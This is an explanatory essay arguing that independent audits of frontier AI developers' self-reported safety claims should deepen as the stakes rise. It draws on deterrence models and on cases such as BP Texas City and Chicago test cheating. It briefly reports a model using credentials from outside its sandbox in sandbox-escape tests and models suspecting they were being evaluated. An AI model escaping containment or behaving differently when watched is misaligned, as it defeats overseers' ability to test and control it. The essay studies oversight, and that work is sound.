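# Independent audit in proportion to the stakes, as a check on self-reported compliance

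## What is a self-reported compliance indicator, and what does an independent audit add?

A self-reported compliance indicator is a measure of safety or compliance that an organisation produces and publishes about itself. Examples include a factory's count of its own accidents and an AI company's statement that its newest model is not yet dangerous. An independent audit is a systematic check of such claims by a qualified party that does not depend on the organisation and can examine evidence the public cannot see. Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, publish many self-reported indicators but have so far faced few independent audits.

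On 22 September 2026 the American developer Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report of its own test results and risk judgments, for its new model Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic watches for AI that speeds up AI research, among other dangers, because riskier models would then arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them. It has set a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that it was below this threshold. It said that its "internal measures" showed no sustained doubling due to AI and that outside testing was consistent with this. Readers could not check much of this, because the most direct evidence (the scores of unreleased models, data on training, and what researchers say about their own work) stays inside the company.

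Some of it did reach an outsider, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR spent about eleven weeks that autumn with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

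Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared this with the system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic had judged one day earlier that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The September card may also have been right, but its readers had to take it on trust, and the margin was not wide.

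### Evaluation, verification, audit

Anthropic's threshold is part of its safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, called this form an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigation Y in place, and must delay the model if necessary to do so. In his example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get such help. A developer that judges its model to be below the threshold therefore doesn't have to add the safeguard or delay the model.

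Some developers also publish risk reports, which are periodic assessments of the risks from their models and of how well their safeguards work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is an argument in which numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, support an overall verdict. Self-reported indicators in this field therefore range from percentages to long arguments.

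Before releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested it in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

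Running such a test is evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Verification is narrower and checks whether a specific claim is true, here that the test gave 3.1%. An auditor may do both. The auditor systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims to tell others whether the stated information is accurate and whether the company meets applicable standards. For the sandbox figure, an auditor could ask whether the company left out other tests with worse results, and what its own framework obliges it to do at 3.1%.

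An audit produces assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the internal auditors' professional body. Assurance comes in degrees, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that auditors can state how much they had to take on trust.

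The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR and a body called Frontier Design. Outside tests like these can show what a model does, but they fall short of an audit because they don't establish whether the company guards the model as it claims to, or who inside the company can overrule the safety team.

### Internal and independent audit

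Large organisations also audit themselves. Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies and financial firms. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, a separate function examines the company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. Its staff are supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information, which few outsiders get. If the company hires an outside firm to do this work, it is still internal audit rather than independent audit, because the findings go to the board and the board decides what to do with them. Independence depends on whom the auditor answers to, so an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access like that of its own staff, can still be independent.

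Frontier developers have various internal checks. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its Safety Advisory Group may review its safety determinations and a board committee may oversee them, which seems to leave open which determinations receive this scrutiny. In Anthropic's August risk report, the company's own model, Claude, reviews part of the risk assessment. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of that report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extended to company-wide governance or to compliance with the safety frameworks.

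An independent auditor usually knows less than an insider, but gives the public a conclusion that the company did not write. METR's work at Anthropic came close to this on one question, with a large gap in the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement to the extent that METR has less reason to want a particular answer. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies do give it access to their models and free use of them.

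### Public and private stakes

A company's private stakes are what it gains if others believe its favourable report. The larger they are, the more reason it has to want a particular answer. How much this should concern everyone else depends on the public stakes, which are the harm to others if the report is false.

In frontier AI, a developer's financial stake and the potential for harm tend to rise together, because a more capable model sells for more and can do more damage in the wrong hands. Safety frameworks strengthen this link, since a developer that reports crossing a threshold must add costly safeguards or accept a delay while its rivals continue. Anthropic also had a stock offering at stake. Scripps News reported in November 2026 that the company planned to go public that month, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever.

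But a developer's gain from a favourable report does not always match the harm a false one could do. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in one of its benchmarks. If that figure were inflated, it would win customers and waste their money, but it would not put many other people in danger. With other capabilities, the danger is great and the company has little to gain. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make novel chemical or biological weapons. It released Fable, the public version, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. If a developer would apply much the same safeguards whatever its verdict, it gains little from a favourable one, but a false favourable verdict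 could still lead to a great many deaths.

A company can even have a private interest in giving the alarming answer. If it sells shares, it has legal reasons to warn investors of the risks it foresees, which may be part of why Anthropic declared in its prospectus that the threshold had been met.

A company has a motive to slant its report when it has a private stake in the result, but the reason to pay someone to check the report is what is at stake for the public. If a rule sent auditors wherever companies had the most to gain, the auditors would spend much of their time checking sales claims.

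### Three ways a favourable report can be wrong

A careful team can report good results in good faith and still be wrong. AI creates unusual opportunities for this kind of error, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Competent independent auditors can catch honest errors by rerunning the tests or by bringing methods and expertise that the company lacks. Such an audit calls for little suspicion of the company, and companies have reason to welcome it. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed.

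Complacent reporting is favourable reporting that nobody inside the company has seriously tried to prove wrong, though nobody intends to deceive. The nearest concept in the auditing literature is groupthink, which Brundage and colleagues borrow from organisational psychology. Members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. Brundage and colleagues add a commercial cause, the pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a release date. Rerunning the company's own tests does little good here, since those tests may never have been likely to produce unfavourable results. The check has to come from someone who chooses the tests and whose task is to prove the report wrong. It is also useful to ask what results would have changed the company's mind, as Mowshowitz did in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about Anthropic's verdict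 that the model's cyberattack capabilities were again below the line.

A deceptive company knows that its report is false. An auditor looking for deception cannot rely on documents that the company prepared for the audit, and needs original records, private conversations with staff, samples that the auditor chooses, and proof that the model being tested is the model in use. This is the most expensive and least developed kind of checking. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rule out significant deception only at the highest of their assurance levels, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

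Honest error, complacency and deception are hard to tell apart from outside. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page original for security specialists, drew attention to a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. The company took eleven months to notice the gap, and revised its past rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, which is evidence against deception. To distinguish honest error from complacency, an outsider would need to know how hard anyone had tried to find holes in the filters during those eleven months, which only internal records could show.

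### Why keep self-reports at all

*Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, says a main reason to keep self-assessments is that the people who build a system know it best. NTIA expected many independent evaluations to start from self-assessments, but thought self-assessments alone were unlikely to suffice because people who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders.

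Self-reports are also faster than audits. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. METR took about eleven weeks to examine one question at one company. During that time Anthropic published system cards for two new releases, and a third came out four days after METR published its findings. Audits also cost more as they go deeper. Brundage and colleagues concede that if only some developers submit to audits, the responsible ones bear an expense that their rivals avoid.

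Confidentiality is the objection companies press hardest against publishing their evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given others a roadmap for going faster, but he accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. A software trade association told NTIA that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments. The association had an interest in saying so, but the worry is reasonable, because such a requirement could make firms complacent. Both arguments weigh against publishing the evidence, but much less against showing it to an auditor who is bound to secrecy.

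### A claim in two parts

The case for auditing in proportion to the stakes combines an empirical claim, that self-reports become less trustworthy as more depends on them, with a recommendation that audits become deeper, more frequent and more independent as the stakes rise. Brundage and colleagues support a version of this recommendation, that the standard of analysis should increase in proportion to what AI systems can do. Several of them work at organisations that assess AI models and would get more work if others agreed.

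The proposition that self-reports become less reliable as the stakes rise and the recommendation to audit more as they rise could each be right without the other. Suppose that one favourable report in a hundred is false, whatever the stakes. If the potential harm grows a thousandfold, so does the expected harm from false reports, and a check that catches half of them is worth a thousand times as much, even though companies are no less honest. On the other hand, reports might become less reliable as the stakes rise while auditors seldom catch the falsehoods that matter, in which case more auditing would mostly create misplaced confidence. Whether reports do become less reliable depends in part on how a company weighs the gain from a false report against the chance of being caught and the consequences if it is.

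## Why might a report become less trustworthy when more depends on it?

Consider a company that knows it has failed a safety requirement and is deciding whether to report a pass. If others believe the false report, the company gains G, perhaps because it can launch a product months earlier. If someone finds out, it loses that gain and pays a penalty F as well. Let q be the detection probability, which is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit catches the falsehood. On average, the lie is then worth (1 − q)G − qF. Admitting the failure brings in nothing, so honesty pays only if

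q ≥ G / (G + F)

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives nearly the same condition for AI agents that report to one another, with an added term for the resources used to compose each report.

Suppose the fine is $1 million, however much the company gained. Deterring a false report worth $1 million then requires a detection probability of 0.50, while one worth $10 million requires 0.91 and one worth $100 million requires 0.99. If audits catch only half of the false reports they cover, the detection probability can't exceed 0.5 even when every report is audited, so any further increase has to come from deeper audits rather than more frequent ones.

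If the fine is k times the gain, the condition becomes q ≥ 1/(k + 1), so the required probability no longer depends on the size of the gain.

| Gain from a false report | q needed if the fine is $1 million | q needed if the fine equals the gain | q needed if the fine is nine times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| $10 million | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| $100 million | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

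Governments set some fines in proportion to the offence and cap others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites China's export control authority, which fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. In the paper's model, catching one offender in five is enough to deter violations at the lower rate, and one in ten at the higher, however large the shipment. The paper also cites Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus a fee of up to $100. That works because tolls are small. With the full fee, deterring evasion of a $5 toll requires catching about 5% of evaders, but a $100 toll would require catching 50%.

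The formula assumes that a company caught lying gives back what it gained. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) instead assumes that offenders keep the gain, so an offence pays whenever the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the probability of detection. On that assumption, a company that stands to gain $10 million and risks a $1 million fine will lie even if it is certain to be caught. The second assumption may be closer to a frontier developer's situation, since nobody can take back a few months' lead over its rivals.

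### How far penalties can replace audits

Because deterrence depends on both detection and punishment, a government could save money on audits by raising fines. Polinsky and Shavell credit this idea to Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). If the government doubles the fine and halves the chance of detection, the expected fine stays the same and enforcement costs less. The logical conclusion is that the government should set the largest fine an offender can pay and make very few checks.

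There are reasons to stop well short of that. Polinsky and Shavell note that heavy sanctions may make juries reluctant to convict and offenders more determined to hide what they did. Auditors also accuse innocent people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models an institution that screens applicants who can fake parts of their applications. An institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties with little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more detection and milder penalties.

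Offenders also can't pay fines larger than their assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. He gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Once an accident has cost the utility its $100 million, further damage costs it nothing.

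Deterring a start-up that has $50 million in assets and $1 billion to gain from a false report requires a detection probability of 0.95, even if the fine takes everything it owns. A far richer company may have enough to lose that the threat of a fine keeps it honest, but it still has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its assets or a thousand times.

Penalties are a particularly poor substitute for audits when a company lies about the risk of a disaster and only the disaster would reveal the lie. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, then q, the chance of detecting the lie, is at most 0.01 without audits. To deter the lie, the penalty would have to be at least 99 times the gain. For a gain of $1 billion, that is $99 billion, payable after a catastrophe that may already have bankrupted the company.

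Shavell finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. Under that rule, taking care frees the company from liability instead of just making an accident less likely. Insurance can also help if the insurer can observe how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. But if the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility has less reason to train them once it is insured. Companies with few assets are also unlikely to buy full cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses they would never have to bear. So insurance works best when someone outside the company can already check what it does, which is much of the purpose of an audit.

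### What pressure does to a "pass"

The public can see a company's report but not how tempted the company was to misreport. Suppose that 10 companies in every 100 are non-compliant, and that compliant companies always report a pass. If 20% of the non-compliant companies also report a pass, there are 92 passes, of which 2 are false, so a company that reports a pass has a 2.2% chance of being non-compliant. If pressure raises that share from 20% to 80%, there are 98 passes, of which 8 are false, and the chance rises to 8.2%. At 100%, every company reports a pass, so a reader learns nothing from one, and the chance is the original 10%.

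A reported failure is still completely reliable in this example, because only non-compliant companies ever report one. Pressure makes only reported passes less reliable, and this is hard to see from outside because the share of companies reporting a pass rises from 92% to 98%, which looks like an improvement in safety.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how pressure and public stakes compound. If the harm from an undetected failure grows tenfold while the share of non-compliant cases that pass rises from 20% to 80%, the expected harm per pass grows almost 38-fold. An independent audit that caught half of the eight false passes would reduce the chance that a remaining pass is false to 4.3%.

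The arithmetic is the same whether the eight companies lied, used an easy test or read an ambiguous result hopefully.

### When a measure becomes a target

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. The distortion begins when rewards or punishments depend on a number that the people being judged can influence, because it is often easier to change the number than the thing it measures. For example, a supervisor can reduce a workshop's reported injuries more quickly by recording them as something else than by spending months making the workshop safer.

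In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart made a related observation about monetary policy, now called Goodhart's law: a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. An indicator may track a goal while nobody is trying to change the indicator, but people who try to change it may do so without affecting the goal. For example, AI models that refuse dangerous requests in a standard test may also tend to refuse them elsewhere. If a developer adjusts a model until it passes that test, the pass may reflect only those adjustments. In that case the developer can report the score honestly, but it no longer predicts whether the model will refuse dangerous requests elsewhere.

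The more a decision depends on a figure that people can fake, the more they gain by faking it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti illustrate this with a lender that scores loan applicants partly on the assets they report. If applicants are honest, giving this figure more weight makes the score more accurate. But doubling the weight also halves the amount an applicant has to invent to pass.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a measure can mislead even if nobody manipulates it. In their multitask model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Effort on one task leaves less time and energy for the others, so a strong bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. The measured number can then improve, and be accurate, while the unmeasured work gets worse. In the simplest case, where an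 hour is equally tiring whatever the task, the worker spends every hour on whichever task pays best. An employer who needs both kinds of task done may therefore do better with a weak bonus or none.

### BP Texas City and complacent reporting

The deterrence condition applies only to companies that know their report is false. A penalty for knowingly filing a false report can even encourage complacency, because a company that never looks for a problem can't knowingly conceal it.

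On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid burst from a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud, and the explosion killed 15 contractors in and around trailers that BP had placed nearby and injured more than 170 people.

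According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), BP's managers judged the refinery largely by its personal injury rate, the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. This rate mostly captures frequent, minor accidents such as falls, and is a poor guide to process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. BP's version also gave a death the same weight as any other injury.

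Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told its supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". Two days before that, the refinery's own safety plan had warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Senior executives had considered stepping in but decided not to because injury rates had improved. BP later appointed an outside panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, in a passage quoted by the trade journalist Izundu.

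BP's incentives fit the multitask model closely. The company measured and rewarded personal safety, and it raised the site's bonuses even though three people had died there in 2004. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion found that managers paid more attention to individual safety because it counted for or against them immediately. Managers could more easily put off spending on equipment, because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". There were also signs of what Campbell described, since the safety plan listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

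Motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting welcome evidence readily while looking hard for flaws in unwelcome evidence, may also have played a part. In February 2005, the refinery's managers had given two senior executives a presentation that covered the three deaths and graded the availability of the plant's machinery a D. The executives therefore had both good and bad news, and they seem to have given the good news more weight. They may simply have misunderstood what an injury rate measures, though, and the documents can't show what they were thinking.

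The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. People depart from a rule, nothing bad happens, and they take this as evidence that the departure was safe. They then judge the next departure against the new habit instead of the original rule. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range the instrument could measure. In nearly half, it stayed there for over an hour. Operators didn't report these deviations and managers didn't review them. The CSB describes the final start-up as "more serious in degree but similar in kind".

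Such habits can last because disasters are rare. A plant with a 1-in-100 chance of disaster each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. For a plant ten times safer, the chance is 99%. Ten years without a disaster are therefore almost no help in telling the two plants apart, though everyone who works at either one will remember those years. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), as Baker's panel was formally known, warned that time without an accident can itself lead to complacency.

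Texas City is a single case, studied so closely because it exploded, and it only partly supports more auditing. Numerous surveys and audits had already found deep-seated safety problems at the refinery, but managers' responses were typically "too little, too late". The federal workplace safety regulator had also inspected the site several times without recognising the danger. According to the CSB, the regulator concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates, so it relied on the same misleading indicator as BP. After the explosion, it found 301 violations and imposed a $21 million fine, which was the largest in its history but about 2% of the refinery's profit from the previous year.

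The Chemical Safety Board counted better tracking of safety indicators among the industry's advances, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. Better tracking should help, although managers can learn to target the new indicators too.

### What pushes companies towards honesty

A company caught in a lie usually loses more than the fine. If customers, investors and regulators stop believing it, it may also lose years of business, and this loss should be added to F in the formula. Deterring a false report worth $100 million to the company takes a detection probability of 0.99 if the company risks only a $1 million fine, but 0.20 if it would also lose $400 million in future business. Large companies tend to have more trust to lose, so the company's loss from being caught can grow with the stakes.

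Reputation deters a company from misreporting only if it expects to be caught while it still has a future to protect. It is a weaker restraint on a company that is close to bankruptcy or believes the next few months will decide whether it survives. Legal liability has a similar weakness because a company cannot lose more than its assets, but within that limit it gives companies, such as Anthropic before its stock offering, a reason to disclose risks.

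Staff can also expose a false report, and a lie is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. If each of ten insiders has an independent 2% chance of exposing a lie, the chance that at least one does is 18%. With fifty insiders it is 64%. Many people may handle a safety report on a frontier model, which would make a lie in it more likely to be exposed than one in a small firm's tax return. The calculation is too optimistic if the insiders hold shares in the company or fear the same boss, because their decisions are then not independent. Whistleblowers also can't expose a report that is wrong through complacency if nobody inside has noticed the error.

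A company is also likely to assign more reviewers to a high-stakes report that regulators and investors will read closely. The extra reviewers should catch more honest errors, but not necessarily complacency. At Texas City, some staff feared retaliation for reporting safety problems, and more reviewers with the same fear might not have helped much.

Around 1981, economists including Milgrom developed a theoretical argument that companies will reveal even bad results because others take silence as bad news. Suppose products have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each company can prove its score at no cost. If nobody publishes, buyers assume an average of 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then assume the silent companies average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the very worst companies have any reason to stay silent.

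The argument works only if companies must prove what they report. If a company could claim a score of 90 without evidence, the worst companies would claim it too, and buyers would learn nothing. The argument also requires that companies have no innocent reason to stay silent. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on commercial grounds, readers couldn't tell whether the missing parts contained bad news or trade secrets, so they had no clear reason to assume the worst.

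Bańka and Chudziak tested something similar with two AI agents, a trader proposing deals and a risk manager approving them. Some deals were within the rules but close to the limit. When the trader submitted these without an explanation, approvals and the pair's joint payoff collapsed. When it attached claims the manager could check, both recovered, and the manager approved few bad deals. But the researchers had built in a rule that rejected most borderline deals without such claims, so the result shows what happens if an audience penalizes missing explanations. It doesn't show whether investors or regulators would do so.

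### When high stakes make reports more reliable

The deterrence condition at the start of this section assumed that the company had failed the requirement and could do nothing about it. Often it could comply at some cost C and then truthfully report a pass. It would receive G with certainty, so all it saves by lying is C. The condition for honesty then becomes

q ≥ C / (G + F)

as long as C is no larger than G. Now a larger gain makes honesty easier to sustain, because a company that lies is gambling with a prize it could have had for sure. If compliance costs $1 million and the fine is $1 million, the required detection probability is 0.50 for a gain of $1 million. It falls to 0.09 for a gain of $10 million and to 0.01 for $100 million, whereas in the original example it rose to 0.91 and 0.99.

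In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a loan applicant can reach the passing score by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by overstating assets, at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1, and an applicant caught lying loses that value plus a further 1. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of lying is 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. If acceptance were worth more than 7 and nothing else changed, the applicant would earn the credential even with a 5% chance of detection.

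Whether high stakes improve a frontier developer's reports therefore depends partly on the cost of compliance. If the developer can meet a requirement by adding an inexpensive filter, a valuable model gives it good reason to add the filter and report truthfully. If it can comply only by withholding the model for months, the cost of compliance grows with the model's value. If no adequate safeguard exists, the temptation to lie grows with the gain from lying unless the penalties grow too.

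Fear of being caught keeps a developer's report accurate only if the developer knows whether it complies and others can discover a false claim soon enough to hurt it. Customers can check a claim about a model's programming ability within days of its release, so exaggerating is risky for a developer that wants to keep them. But they have no way to check whether the model would fail to help someone build a biological weapon, or whether staff follow the developer's security rules. Such claims matter much more to the public than programming scores do, yet without an audit the developer is less likely to be caught lying about them and may never discover its own honest mistakes.

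## What happens to reports in other fields when an independent check is added or removed?

In theory, people who report on themselves will slant their reports if nobody can check them. Researchers have tested this in taxation, accounting, air pollution, schools and car emissions by comparing the reports with independent measurements. One such comparison can show that unchecked reports are biased, meaning that their errors tend to favour whoever wrote them. To show that the bias grows with the stakes, a researcher has to repeat the comparison at several levels of private or public stakes and find that the gap between report and measurement widens as the stakes rise.

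### Reports that nobody else can contradict

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran an experiment on more than 40,000 Danes who filed income tax returns. They thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. In Denmark, third parties report most income to the tax authority; employers report wages, for example, and banks report interest. The audits showed that taxpayers had hidden well under 1% of this income, but around 40% of the income they had to report themselves, such as the profits of a one-person business.

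Having income that no third party reported predicted evasion much better than age, sex or other personal traits did. This makes it less likely that self-employed people evade more just because they are less honest than employees to begin with. The true figure for self-reported income may be higher than 40%, since auditors can't trace every cash payment.

The following year, the researchers sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that an audit was certain and others that it was as likely as not. People who received a warning declared more self-reported income, and the warning of a certain audit had the larger effect. People the authority had audited the year before also declared more. Neither the letters nor the earlier audits changed what people declared of their wages and other third-party income, where they had little room to cheat. This is what the deterrence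 condition would predict, and the random choice of recipients makes it good evidence that the threat of a check leads to more honest reports.

Third-party reporting worked better than the threat of an audit, but it depends on an outsider, such as an employer reporting wages, who already knows the answer and has no strong reason to hide it. Few safety claims can be confirmed this way, so someone has to check them directly.

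The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of a listed company to report whether its internal controls work. Internal controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors in the accounts, such as having a second person approve each payment. Section 404(b) also requires the company's independent auditor to examine the controls and report on them. In July 2010, Congress permanently removed the audit requirement for companies with less than $75 million in public float, the value of the shares that outside investors can trade, according to *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. Managers of these companies still have to report on their controls, but no independent auditor has to examine them.

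In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated this exemption's savings and costs between 2007 and 2014. They compared how audit fees had grown since 2003 at exempt and non-exempt companies, as the law blog freewritings.law (2018) describes, and concluded that exempt companies had saved $388 million in total. The costs came from companies that reported working controls when their controls were probably faulty. Because these companies left the faults in place, their operating performance was an estimated $719 million lower. Their share prices also took longer to fall than if investors had known about the faults, a delay the researchers valued at $935 million.

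The two costs total $1.65 billion, more than four times the savings, but this overstates the overall loss. When someone sells an overpriced share, the seller gains what the buyer loses, so much of the $935 million moved from one investor to another. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, and it alone is nearly twice the savings. But that estimate depends on faulty controls having caused the poor performance, and bad management may have caused both. The researchers also had to infer which exempt companies were misreporting, because no auditor had examined those companies' controls.

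Some of these companies may have known about the faults and kept quiet, while others may have been complacent and never looked hard enough to find any. Investors would have been misled either way, and an auditor could have caught both. The study covers only small companies and doesn't compare them by how much they had to gain from a clean report. Like the Danish audits, it therefore shows that unchecked reports are biased, but not that the bias grows with the stakes.

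### When more depends on the result

Before 1996, the Chicago public schools used a standardised multiple-choice test mainly to tell teachers and parents how children were doing. That year a new head of the school system began attaching consequences to the results. A school where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and if it didn't improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. Pupils in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up. School staff still collected the answer sheets and "cleaned" them, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, before anyone outside the school saw them.

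Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for signs that teachers or administrators had changed pupils' test answers. They had every answer given by pupils in the third to seventh grades from 1993 to 2000, in more than 40,000 classes, counting each class once a year. Cheating often leaves two signs. A class's scores jump in one year and then stall or drop in the next, because the children hadn't learned what the scores implied. The answers also show improbable patterns, such as half the class giving the same correct answers to a run of hard questions. In most classes the two signs were only weakly related. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, however, sudden jumps in scores were far more common than the rest of the data would predict. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4–5% of classes each year.

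They probably missed many cases. When they tested their method by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the changes less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher, whose pupils improved by the same amount, only 2% of the time.

In 2002 the school district let them test the method directly. A few weeks after the annual test, more than 100 classes took another under conditions that kept teachers from cheating. The table gives the average gain since the previous year's test, in points on the test's standard scale. The figures are for reading, except those for the randomly chosen classes, which combine reading and mathematics.

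| Type of class | Gain on the original test | Gain on the controlled retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspected cheaters had reported twice the city's average gain of 14.3 points, but on the retest their gain was slightly below that average. Classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains on the retest. The independent check therefore both exposed false reports and cleared good teachers whose results might otherwise have looked suspicious.

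The 1996 reforms let Jacob and Levitt see how cheating changed as private stakes rose. By their strictest definition, about 1.1% of classes cheated on any one part of the test. In classes whose past results were one standard deviation below average, one of the two new policies raised this rate by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65. Classes equally far above average showed no significant change. The increase was large for such modest pressure. The district didn't restructure any elementary school on probation in those years, and the promotion rule didn't directly affect teachers' pay. Cheating was also more common where more of the pupils' scores counted in the official results.

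Other things may have changed in Chicago after 1996, but to explain the result they would have had to affect weak classes and not strong ones. The result is therefore fair evidence that bias grows with private stakes. However, the rise in cheating across all classes together was not statistically significant, and higher stakes made little difference to teachers whose honest results were already good enough.

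Air pollution data show the same pattern. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on airborne particles, and a county that exceeds them can face stricter rules for its factories and lose federal money for roads. During the 2000s, many monitoring stations measured particles only one day in six, on dates that the EPA published in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images to estimate pollution on the other five days as well. The data covered 1,193 stations in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

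On average, the air held 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% in counties whose average reading in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap in counties whose average had been far below it.

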